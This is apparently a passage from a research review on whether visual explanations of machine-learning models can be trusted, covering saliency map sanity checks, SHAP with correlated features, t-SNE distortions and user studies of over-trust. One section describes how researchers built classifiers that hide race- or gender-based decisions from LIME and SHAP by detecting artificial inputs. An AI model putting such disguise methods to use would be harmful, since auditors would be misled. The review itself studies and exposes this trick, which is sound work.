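If a tool misled doctors about the model, they would correct the wrong things, and a hospital would gain little from their knowledge even if it had recruited enough of them. Heatmaps, feature-importance bars and two-dimensional maps all simplify a model or its data, and researchers have tested how far each can be trusted.

### How heatmaps work

An image classifier gives each class, such as "bird", a score. The simplest heatmap shows, for every pixel, how much the bird score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. This is the gradient $\partial S/\partial x$ of the class score $S$ with respect to the image $x$.

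Gradient maps look speckled, so researchers have developed several variants:

- Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's derivative by the pixel's own value.
- Integrated gradients averages the derivatives along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the two images.
- SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image.
- Guided backpropagation discards negative values while working back through the network, which leaves clean outlines.
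- GradCAM, a relative of class activation maps, uses the network's last layer of image features. It weights each feature by its average derivative, adds the features up and keeps the positive part, which gives a coarse patch of colour.

Clean outlines look more convincing than speckles, but a convincing picture may have little to do with the network.

### Randomising the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) presents a test that does not require knowing what the correct heatmap looks like. Everything a network has learned is in its weights. Replacing the weights with random numbers leaves the network unable to recognise anything, so a heatmap that depends on what it learned should change completely.

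The researchers did this to smaller networks trained on images of digits and clothing, and to a network trained on ImageNet photographs, where they started with the layer nearest the output and worked back toward the input.

| Method | Heatmap after randomising the weights |
|---|---|
| Gradient, GradCAM | Changed |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Positive and negative values became scrambled, but the outline of the bird remained |
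| Guided backpropagation, alone or combined with GradCAM | Did not change |

A second test used networks trained on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of these meaningless labels. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the strokes of a handwritten digit, although the network classified new digits no better than chance.

Guided backpropagation produces pictures much like those of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model. Gradient times input fails because the background of a digit has the value zero, and zero times any derivative is zero, so the digit's shape shows up whatever the network has learned. A person who sees a neatly outlined bird may wrongly conclude that the network has recognised it.

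*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this, finding that the test's result depends on the images. On images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation passed a modified test and did as well as the plain gradient.

Some newer methods pass the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised the weights of its image classifier and found that the classifier's built-in heatmaps changed greatly. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) found the same for the heatmaps from its own method. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because a heatmap can depend on the weights and still misrepresent what they do.

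An accurate heatmap also leaves out how the network uses the parts of the image it highlights. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows a photograph of a dog with two heatmaps, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". Both highlight the dog's face, and they look almost the same. Papers usually print only the map for the correct class, so readers don't see that the map for a wrong class can look much like it.

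### SHAP and correlated features

SHAP, which produced the bars on the diabetes dashboard, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's prediction for one patient and its average prediction. The calculation has three steps:

1. Start from the average prediction, as if nothing were known about the patient.
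2. Reveal the features one at a time and record how much each one changes the expected prediction.
3. Repeat this for every possible order and average each feature's changes.

In symbols, with $M$ features,

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{M!}\sum_R \left[v(S_R \cup \{i\}) - v(S_R)\right],$$

where $S_R$ is the set of features revealed before feature $i$ in the order $R$, and $v(S)$ is the expected prediction when only the features in $S$ are known.

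The difficult step is filling in the unknown features. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways to do this. The interventional version draws the unknown values from the whole population, while the observational version draws them from people who resemble the patient on the known features.

Suppose a model's risk score equals a patient's waist measurement, and the model does not use body mass index (BMI). Both measurements are scaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The patient scores 1 on both.

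| Version | Order of revealing | Credit to waist | Credit to BMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | Either | 1 | 0 |
| Observational | Waist first | 1 | 0 |
| Observational | BMI first | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Observational | Average | 0.55 | 0.45 |

In the third row, learning that BMI is 1 raises the expected waist measurement to 0.9, so BMI gets the credit for that rise. An expert who saw the resulting bars might untick BMI to stop the model relying on it, but the predictions wouldn't change. When Chen and colleagues predicted five-year mortality for 25,535 people with a model that did not use BMI, observational SHAP still gave BMI some of the credit.

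The interventional version avoids this mistake but creates unlikely patients, such as one with a very large waist and a very low BMI. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) shows that some of these cases lie far outside the training data, where the model extrapolates. The bars may then partly reflect the model's predictions for kinds of patients it will never be used on.

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between the interventional and observational versions depends on the purpose. In a model of loan defaults, they replaced each applicant's highest-ranked features with average values, and the predicted risk fell much more when they used the interventional ranking. In a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, they found more of the 40 with the observational ranking. An expert who is deciding what to change in a model therefore usually needs the interventional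 version, while a biologist looking for genes to study may prefer the observational one.

Even the direction of a bar can depend on a comparison point that the user doesn't see. If each unit of glucose adds 0.01 to a risk score, a patient with a reading of 120 gets a bar of −0.2 compared with an average of 140, but +1.2 compared with zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites work in which integrated gradients gave opposite signs for most features when the comparison point changed from zero to the mean. It treats both results as legitimate answers to different questions, as long as the tool's designers say which comparison point they used.

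Retraining can also change the explanation. Waist and BMI are so closely correlated that one training run may produce a model that relies on waist and the next a model that relies on BMI, with almost equal accuracy. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports this kind of instability in 68% of 77 public datasets. It also proves that when features are correlated like this, no ranking can at once reflect the individual model, survive retraining and put every feature in order. Averaging over many retrained models gives stable bars but leaves the correlated features tied. Because the dashboard retrains the model after every edit, a nurse who removes one measurement and sees the other bars change places may think the edit caused it, even if retraining alone could have.

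Some critics object to the very definition of Shapley values. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) constructs cases in which the exact Shapley value is zero for a feature that matters to a prediction and nonzero for one that doesn't. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) describes corrected scores meant to prevent this.

### Models built to look harmless

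The invented patients also give a dishonest developer a way to hide what a model does. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this with both methods, which study a model by running it on artificial cases. LIME alters a case many times, records the model's predictions and fits a simple linear model to them.

Slack and colleagues wrote classifiers that based every decision on race or gender, then trained a detector to tell real cases from artificial ones. The disguised model applied the biased rule to cases the detector judged real and used a harmless feature for the rest. The table shows how often the disguise kept race or gender from ranking first in the explanations of test cases.

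| Dataset | Cases | Hidden from LIME | Hidden from SHAP | Agreement with the biased rule when disguised from SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of reoffending (COMPAS) | 6,172 | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Crime rates of communities | 1,994 | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The models disguised from LIME followed the biased rule in every test case. SHAP was harder to fool, and the models disguised from it departed from the biased rule in 9% to 25% of cases.

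A hospital that builds its own model has little reason to fear this trick, but one that buys a model might. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence. A simple table of decisions for each group would have exposed these models without any explanations, because they decided real cases by race or gender.

### Maps that show clusters

Visual analytics systems often show data on a map made by t-SNE or a similar method called UMAP, although *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that scientists themselves more often use simpler linear projections. t-SNE works as follows:

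1. For each item $i$, it converts the distances $d_{ij}$ to all other items into probabilities of being neighbours:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i} \exp(-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

2. It sets the width $\sigma_i$ so that every item has about the same effective number of neighbours. The user chooses this number, which is called the perplexity.
3. It places the items on a plane, calculates similar probabilities from their positions, and moves them until the two sets of probabilities match as well as possible.

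t-SNE enlarges dense groups and shrinks sparse ones, so a cluster's size on the map means nothing. Distill's *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* demonstrates this and warns that distances between clusters may mean nothing either. It also maps 500 random points from a 100-dimensional space. With the perplexity setting at 2, the points appear to form dramatic clusters, and at 30 they spread out evenly. Typical values are between 5 and 50, but anyone who adjusts the setting until a pattern appears could easily end up with false clusters.

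Choosing perplexity carefully solves only part of the problem. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that adding the same constant $C$ to every squared distance leaves the map unchanged. The factor $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$ cancels because it appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator of t-SNE's conditional probabilities.

Suppose the squared distance between two patients is 1 if they belong to the same group and 4 if they don't. Patients in different groups are then twice as far apart as patients in the same group. Adding 100 to every squared distance gives 101 and 104, or distances of about 10.05 and 10.20. The groups have almost merged, and the silhouette score, which measures separation and has a maximum of 1, falls from 0.5 to about 0.015. But t-SNE can still draw exactly the same two clusters.

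Bergam and colleagues started with real measurements of 2,638 cells and made an impostor dataset with far weaker clusters. Its t-SNE map was hardly distinguishable from the original's. They also proved that t-SNE can't place one point very far from all the others. In their tests, distant outliers often ended up inside a cluster, so an expert looking for faulty records on the map could miss them.

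Biologists disagree about whether such maps are worth making. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, call the maps counter-productive even for exploring data. They compared t-SNE and UMAP with a method that forces the cells into the shape of an elephant, and that method preserved distances between and within cell types about as well or better.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced that result but replied that biologists mainly want to know which cells belong together. On the same three datasets, a cell's neighbours on a t-SNE or UMAP map identified its type with over 90% accuracy, against less than 62% for the elephant and for a linear projection. The cell types in those datasets came from clustering, so they repeated the comparison on simulated cells of known types and reached the same conclusion. The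 maps preserved exact neighbours less well, keeping under 40% of a cell's ten nearest neighbours among its ten nearest on the map.

These findings are compatible, because Bergam and colleagues' impostor kept every cell's neighbours in the same order. Ignoring a constant added to every squared distance can even help, since random noise in many measurements has roughly that effect. An expert could reasonably use a map to look for a film whose label differs from its neighbours' labels, but dividing a disease into two types because the map shows a gap would be much riskier.

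Designers can also make the uncertainty visible. Repeated runs of a projection on the same data can produce different maps, so *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) combines several runs. The software in *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* shows where a map distorts distances.

### False cues that nobody suspects

Heatmaps helped the plant physiologists discover that their network was relying on agar. But the physiologists already suspected a problem, and the agar was visible in the images. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests what happens when users don't already suspect a problem.

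They trained networks on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. They planted a false cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) in the training images of one class. To test whether a network relied on the cue, they added it to images of other classes and counted how often the prediction switched. They called a network faulty if its prediction switched more than 85% of the time, and normal if it switched less than 10%.

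The next table gives results for plain gradient heatmaps and the hospital tag. The numbers measure how similar two heatmaps look. Random images score close to 0, and anything above 0.75 counts as very similar.

| Heatmaps compared | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on tagged images, and an ideal map showing only the tag | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Normal network on tagged images, and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
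| Faulty and normal networks on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag when a faulty network relied on it, but they highlighted it almost as much for networks that ignored it. In the dog photographs, they highlighted it slightly more for the networks that ignored it. A user who saw a highlighted tag could therefore wrongly conclude that a sound model relied on it. The two kinds of network produced different heatmaps for untagged images, but a heatmap can't highlight a tag that isn't there, and users rarely have a normal network for comparison. None of the heatmap methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even though the researchers knew about it.

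Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they would recommend a dog classifier. People who saw only the faulty model's predictions gave it a median of 4. Those who also saw explanations, but had no warning about false cues, gave it a median of 3, so the explanations made them more cautious without making them reject the model. Among people who had been warned, only the group shown explanations from TCAV gave a median below 3. TCAV measures how much a concept chosen in advance, such as "tag", affects a prediction, so it can only test concepts that somebody has thought of.

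A reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), proposes a different way to score explanations and argues that some may reveal unsuspected cues after all.

### Features inside a language model

Researchers also look for features that people can understand in the internal activity of language models. One method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents this activity as a long list of features, with only a few active at a time. A display might then rank a feature for medical text among the most important for an answer.

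*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared rankings of feature importance with the measured effects of interventions. In one part of the experiment, rankings from SHAP and two other methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80 but corresponded poorly to the measured effects. Agreement between methods is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right, because they may share an error. Attributions for individual cases were better than overall ones at showing the direction of an effect, but their apparent advantage in showing its importance disappeared once the researchers accounted for how active each feature was. It is unclear whether this holds for other models, but a person who switched off the top-ranked feature could easily find that it had less effect than expected.

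### Models simple enough to read

Rudin proposes using models that people can read directly for important decisions, instead of explaining complicated ones. Rudin argues that an explanation that matched a model perfectly would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and users can't tell which cases it gets wrong.

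An explanation may predict a model's output very well and still give the wrong reasons. For example, a model might predict arrests from age and criminal record alone. If these are correlated with race, a surrogate model could imitate it quite accurately using race, and a defendant would hear a reason that the original model did not use.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to judge the risk of reoffending. It needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of them independently, about $1 - 0.99^{130} \approx 73\%$ of the forms will contain an error. On data from one Florida county, three rules did about as well. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. An algorithm called CORELS found these rules by minimising

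$$\text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, for example, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point.

Readable models can also help people improve the data. Rudin reports that in a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, but understanding the results and reprocessing the data led to significant improvements. This supports expert steering, though it is one person's account of a project without a comparison group.

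The readable pneumonia model was as accurate as a random forest, which supports Rudin's claim that simple models often suffice for tables of meaningful measurements. The claim is harder to defend for images and text. Rudin and Carlson (2019) say in *The Secrets of Machine Learning* that an accurate and readable model can "pretty much always" be found, even for deep neural networks, but nobody has produced a readable substitute for a large language model.

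Readable models don't solve the problem of correlated features either. A doctor can see that a model uses waist size and ignores BMI, but may wrongly infer that BMI has nothing to do with the disease. Simple models also aren't always easier to judge. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) asked 796 people which of two models of rental prices was more accurate. On one version of the data, people who saw the weights of one type of simple model were right 47% of the time, compared with 70% for those who saw SHAP bars and 60% for those who saw random bars.

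### Checking what a display suggests

Galinkin (2022), in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, concludes that relying on LIME, SmoothGrad and SHAP may be worse than not using them. That conclusion seems too strong if people treat a display as a source of hypotheses, as Lause and colleagues recommend for maps. Rudin accepts that an explanation would have shown that a network was reading the word "portable" on X-rays, which identified the type of machine.

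Practitioners should check a visual explanation without relying on the display that prompted the check. If a heatmap highlights a hospital tag, they can add the tag to other images and see whether the predictions change, as Adebayo and colleagues did to confirm which networks were faulty. If a SHAP chart shows a long bar for BMI, they can vary BMI while keeping the other measurements the same. If a map shows two groups of patients, they can compare the groups' distances in the original data. Each check takes a few minutes, but somebody must first suspect the right problem, and none of the heatmaps would have led a user to suspect the blurred background.

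## Whether visual explanations win too much trust

A chart can show a fault plainly without making anyone suspicious. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) planted faults in a dataset and watched professional model builders look at charts of the result.

### The spike at 38

The researchers interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems in their daily work, then built six of those problems into a test. The test used data from the 1994 US census and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

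Missing values are a common problem, and analysts often replace them with the average. To imitate a case where this does harm, the researchers changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data. Suppose 250 of 10,000 people are really 38, and 100 of those 250 are high earners. If 300 high earners of other ages are also recorded as 38, the share of high earners at that recorded age rises from 40% to 73%. The model learned this pattern, so its predictions jumped at 38.

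Eleven data scientists explored the data and the model. Five had SHAP charts, and six had the curves of a generalized additive model, the readable type of model used for the pneumonia patients. The researchers asked a question about each problem and gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion.

| Problem | What the researchers did | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated data | Asked if a model trained on 1994 data would work today | 10 of 11 |
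| Too few cases for debugging | Asked for improvements based on 20 misclassified people | 8 of 11 |
| Missing values | Changed ages to 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Included education twice, as a category and as a number | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Divided weekly working hours into four broad bands | 3 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Gave federal employees three different job labels | 1 of 11 |

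In the first two rows, the question nearly stated the problem. In the other four, participants had to notice something odd themselves, and they did so in only 11 of 44 cases. They were still confident, rating their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Others trusted the tools partly because they were popular and publicly available.

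The chart correctly showed that the model treated being 38 as a sign of a high income, so a more faithful explanation wouldn't have helped here. The test score probably didn't reveal the problem either. The researchers seem likely to have altered the records before setting some aside for testing, in which case the test set contained the same error and the model scored higher for learning it.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data and models. For 97 of them, the researchers rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, so the content of the charts had some influence. But they rated the model as no less ready for use than people who saw the correct charts did. Across all groups, about two-thirds gave it a favourable rating.

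When asked what the score on a chart's axis represented, fewer than 6% of participants described it accurately, and about half were wrong or had no idea. Participants read the additive model's curves more accurately than the SHAP charts and found the curves less tiring. Those with more experience tended to have less confidence in the model, but the correlation was weak (−0.27), and one of the people who worried about the spike had only two months' experience.

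These results show that people using the tools missed a great deal, but they can't establish whether the tools were the cause, because nobody worked without a tool.

### Working without an explanation tool

A later experiment, reported in *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024), included the missing comparison. The researchers gave 119 ML practitioners the same census data with two of the planted errors and asked them five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model. One group had an ordinary programming notebook and had to find or write the code for any explanation it wanted. Two groups had ready-made charts, and two had interactive tools for exploring the model.

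| Group | People | Minutes on the questions | Effort (1–7) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation tool | 25 | 19.7 | 4.2 | 59% |
| Charts of an additive model | 24 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 44% |
| SHAP charts | 25 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 42% |
| Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard | 22 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 41% |
| Google's What-If Tool | 23 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 42% |

The percentages understate how badly the groups with tools did, because someone who guessed would score 40%. Each question had five options, and the researchers counted two as correct.

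Kaur and colleagues explain the result by "satisficing", or settling for an answer that seems good enough. As evidence, they note that people with tools often chose plausible answers. But three of the five options were plausible, and the groups with tools chose them 60% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. The figures therefore also fit a simpler explanation, that people shown charts hardly engaged with the questions.

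The comparison is somewhat unfair to the tools. One wrong option in each question was meant to look right to someone who glanced at the chart, which mostly put the groups that had charts from the start at risk of error. The group without tools had the hardest task, so its less motivated members may have dropped out.

That group could also get explanations by clicking on hints, and for at least one question the hint contained the same chart that the other groups saw immediately. Its members used about twice as many hints as the people with ready-made charts, and were more likely to read documentation and write code. They may have done better because they had to look for the information, and so had a question in mind by the time they found it.

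The interactive tools are the most similar to those experts use for steering. Kaur and colleagues had expected them to make people think harder. Participants who used them reported more effort than those with static charts, but they spent it navigating the tool, and their answers were no better. One What-If Tool user complained of "a ton of colors + words + toggles". A simpler interface might have done better, but interactivity alone didn't encourage careful thought.

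### An unfair model with accurate charts

In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) tested whether charts can persuade people to accept a model they should reject. They used the records of about 20,000 people who took the US bar exam, the qualifying exam for lawyers, between 1991 and 1997. Their model ignored grades and every other academic measure. It predicted that Black men would fail and everyone else would pass.

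This rule was right for 93.7% of the candidates. A model that predicted a pass for everybody would have been right more often, because 94.8% of candidates passed the exam. It would have made about 1,040 mistakes, one for each candidate who failed, while the discriminatory model made about 1,260. The two models differ only in their predictions for Black men. Predicting that they would all fail corrects the mistakes about those who failed but adds a mistake about each one who passed. This added about 220 mistakes overall, so about 220 more Black men must have passed than failed, which means the discriminatory model was wrong about most of them.

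The researchers recruited 83 people online, showed each of them eight candidates with the model's predictions, and asked them to judge whether each candidate would pass. Everyone saw the candidate's profile and read that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the model. A second group also saw statistics about the model's accuracy. A third group saw all of this plus histograms comparing the candidate's grades and other measurements with everyone else's, and profiles of three similar candidates.

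All the extra information was accurate, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and gender. The histograms even suggested that it used everything. The profiles of similar candidates showed their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped hide that the model predicted every Black man would fail.

People who saw all the information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups combined, a difference of about one candidate in eight. Over-reliance was also higher, at 89.3% of errors compared with 75.3%. The average trust score was 16.8 in the group with the least information and 25.3 in the group with the most.

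The effect on perceived fairness was weaker. People with the least information rated the model's fairness across races 3.9 out of 7, while both other groups rated it 4.8. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ reliably. When people explained their views in their own words, 12 of the 28 with the least information mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, a higher share than in either of the other groups. Nobody worked out exactly what the model was doing.

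The experiment was small, and its participants were members of the public who couldn't test the model. The display they saw deliberately left out the relevant facts. A feature-importance chart would have shown bars only for race and gender, so participants would probably have seen what the model relied on. The experiment therefore shows that irrelevant explanations can mislead people, not that relevant ones do. A designer could include irrelevant explanations without intending to deceive, since histograms and an overall accuracy figure are standard parts of a dashboard, including the one the health workers used to edit the diabetes data.

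### Reading too much into an explanation

People can also misread an explanation that is accurate and relevant. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested 200 people on four kinds of explanation for simple models. For each explanation, participants judged one statement about something it showed and one about something it did not.

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would alter a prediction. Suppose a loan applicant is 2 points short of approval, each extra $1,000 of income adds 1 point, and each missed payment costs 20 points. The explanation might be that the applicant needs another $2,000 of income. This is correct, but it doesn't show how much each factor matters, so someone could easily conclude that income matters most to this model when a missed payment matters far more.

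Participants understood feature-importance charts and maps of a model's decisions better than counterfactuals and descriptions of the model's structure. But they also drew more unsupported conclusions from the charts and maps. People who misread an explanation in this way were more confident than those who recognised its limits.

This makes it risky to judge a display by how clear people find it. A nurse who correctly reads that glucose has the longest bar may infer that the model treats glucose in a medically sensible way, which the bar's length doesn't show. Xuan and colleagues used simple models and faithful explanations, so the technical flaws of methods like SHAP can't account for the misreadings. Those flaws would be an additional problem.

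### Trust and reliance

Researchers usually measure trust, an attitude, with a questionnaire, and they measure reliance by what people do. Correll and colleagues found that the two rose together, but they don't always.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people from the general public estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula and others only its predictions. The formula used either two features or eight, but both versions gave the same predictions for ordinary apartments. The two-feature version added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot to a fixed amount.

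In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were better at working out what the model would predict. They also reported slightly more confidence in its predictions than people who saw the eight-feature model without its formula. Yet both groups followed the model equally closely, as measured by how far their own estimates were from its predictions.

On ordinary apartments, people with a model estimated prices better than people without one but worse than the model alone, so following the model more closely would have helped them. The same people relied on the model too much for an apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. The model's price for it was much too high, and their estimates were worse than those of people who had no model. An average trust score can't show that participants trusted the model too little on ordinary apartments and too much on an unusual one.

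Seeing the model's formula made people worse at correcting its mistakes. The researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, where the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the predicted price. People who could see that calculation corrected the prediction less than people who couldn't. The second experiment, with prices closer to the US average, produced the same result.

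A one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms looks strange even to people with no training in property valuation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that participants overlooked this because they were focused on the formula. They had also asked participants to guess the model's prediction first. Those who could see the formula guessed accurately, and may then have kept their own valuations too close to that guess.

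Two more experiments supported this account. In one, people estimated all the prices before they learned there was a model. In the other, some people saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. In both, the disadvantage of seeing the formula disappeared. The warning also improved people's estimates overall.

These findings qualify the case for readable models but don't refute it. The researchers themselves used the formula to find apartments on which the model would fail, which would have been much harder with a model they couldn't read. A formula may help people more when they search it for faults than when they see it while deciding about a single case.

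### Correcting a system and trusting it

So far, these experiments suggest that displays increase trust or reliance more often than they should. Asking people to correct a system may have the opposite effect. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, had 153 people check 90 images from a system that supposedly detected faces. In half the conditions, people only marked each result as right or wrong. In the other half, they were asked to correct the mistakes by deleting or drawing boxes, and were told the system would learn from their corrections.

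The researchers had in fact prepared all the results in advance, without a learning system, and every version contained 18 errors. Over three rounds, accuracy rose from 70% to 90% in some versions, fell from 90% to 70% in others, and stayed at 80% in the rest. People who corrected the boxes judged the system less accurate and trusted it less, whichever version they saw. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting an error makes it more memorable, whereas people quickly pass over the results they agree with.

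The follow-up, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), gave less clear results. It tested the effect of making corrections separately from the effect of believing that the system was learning. The belief made no detectable difference. People who made corrections thought the system had changed for the worse, but their trust was not significantly lower, and the difference in their accuracy estimates just missed significance. The abstract nevertheless reports that giving feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy. The experiment also reused data from the earlier study for two of its four groups, so it isn't an independent replication.

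Two new experiments, with 144 crowd workers and 94 computing students, used a program that sorted passages from history and computer-science textbooks. Some participants could change the list of words the program displayed to explain its sorting, which is much closer to steering than drawing boxes is. Giving feedback had no significant effect on participants' trust in the program or their estimates of its accuracy.

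The researchers think the difference arises because a face is either in the picture or not, while the best five words are partly a matter of opinion. This is plausible, but the tasks also differed in other ways. In the text experiments, everyone saw the program's reasons, and each round had half as many examples.

More worryingly, people in all the groups in the text experiments thought the program had become more accurate, even those whom the researchers had given no reason to expect a change. In fact, it was right 80% of the time in every round. Participants may simply have got used to how the program worked. With images, accuracy was also constant, but people thought it had declined.

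Other research suggests that control can make a system more attractive. Honeycutt and colleagues cite work by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its results. In another study they discuss, users of a citation-recommendation tool found the same recommendations more relevant when they could adjust the weights behind them. Trust did not change significantly among the health workers who edited the diabetes data. The evidence therefore does not show that steering generally raises or lowers people's trust in a model.

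### Getting people to check

Explanations reduced over-reliance in some conditions of a study by Vasconcelos and Jörke (2022), *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Participants had to find the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI, and the researchers varied how much effort it took participants to do the work themselves and how much they gained from it. Vasconcelos and Jörke argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit.

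A good explanation can be much easier to check than the problem is to solve. If an AI marks a route through a maze, a person can follow it and see whether it goes through a wall. A bar chart explaining a patient's diabetes risk score can show a nurse that glucose contributed most, but it offers no quick way to check whether the score is right. This may be one reason why explanations so often fail to help people catch a model's mistakes.

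Another remedy is to make people think before they see the model's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several such designs, including one that required people to decide for themselves first. The designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the ones that reduced it most.

In 2024, Kaur and colleagues similarly found that practitioners who answered more questions correctly tended to be less confident in their answers and more suspicious of the data. Those who found their set-up easier to use reported less effort. These correlations don't show that an awkward tool makes people more accurate, and the interactive tools were awkward and unhelpful. But the correlations are a reason to distrust evaluations, common in visual analytics research, in which a few experts say they like a tool.

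Asking people to decide first also takes time on every case, including the many that the model gets right. Warnings about unusual cases take less time. A program can easily flag a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms because the combination is rare. It would be less likely to flag a pneumonia patient with asthma, because such patients are not unusual and the problem comes from how hospitals treated all of them.

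### From using a model to building one

Most of these experiments tested people who used a finished model and could not change it. Only Kaur and colleagues' two studies tested people who build models, and those participants inspected a model but did not edit it. They also weren't experts in the subject of the data, as doctors are with medical data, although no such expertise is needed to see that turning 38 doesn't give someone a high income.

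Professionals may not make the same mistakes as lay participants. Honeycutt and colleagues cite earlier work in which domain experts were more likely than novices to examine a system's outputs before deciding whether to rely on them. But professional training evidently doesn't guarantee the right amount of reliance, since the pathologists described earlier sometimes abandoned correct answers for an AI's wrong ones, while the radiologists gave an AI too little weight.

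Over-trust can do more damage in steering, because a wrongly accepted edit may affect every later patient, not just one. But someone building a model has more chance to discover the mistake, because they have time for the kinds of checks described earlier. People in Correll and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, had only eight predictions and could not ask for more.

The findings about attention seem most likely to apply to experts steering a model. People overlooked the extra bathrooms when they had a formula to study, and practitioners with ready-made charts spent a fifth as long on the questions as those without. An expert reviewing 90 curves for a sepsis model might overlook things for the same reason. The remedy may apply too. If Kaur and colleagues had asked each data scientist to sketch how income changes with age before showing the model's curve, nobody would have drawn a spike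 at 38, and the difference would have been hard to ignore. No one has tested this on people steering a model.

It is less clear how the findings about feedback apply. Participants in Honeycutt and colleagues' study made corrections that had no effect, whereas real steering changes the model, and people usually see a new accuracy figure afterwards. That figure could correct a false impression of progress, but it could also strengthen one if it comes from data the person has already used to choose between edits.

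Many designers of visual tools want to increase trust. Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues (2020), in *The State of the Art in Enhancing Trust in Machine Learning Models*, surveyed 200 papers on using visualization to do this. They also sent a questionnaire to people who work with machine learning, and most of the 27 who replied were enthusiastic. The respondents wanted to see details of the data, the settings and the importance of each feature, and few thought a single well-designed performance measure would be enough.

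One of them warned, however, that visual steering could lead people to "fish" for the results they want. Charts could make this kind of overfitting harder to notice. A doctor who tries twenty edits and keeps the one with the highest score also gets new bars and curves for that model. If the practitioner who found a reason to accept the spike at 38 is typical, the doctor will probably find a medical reason for the edit too, even if it scored highest by luck.
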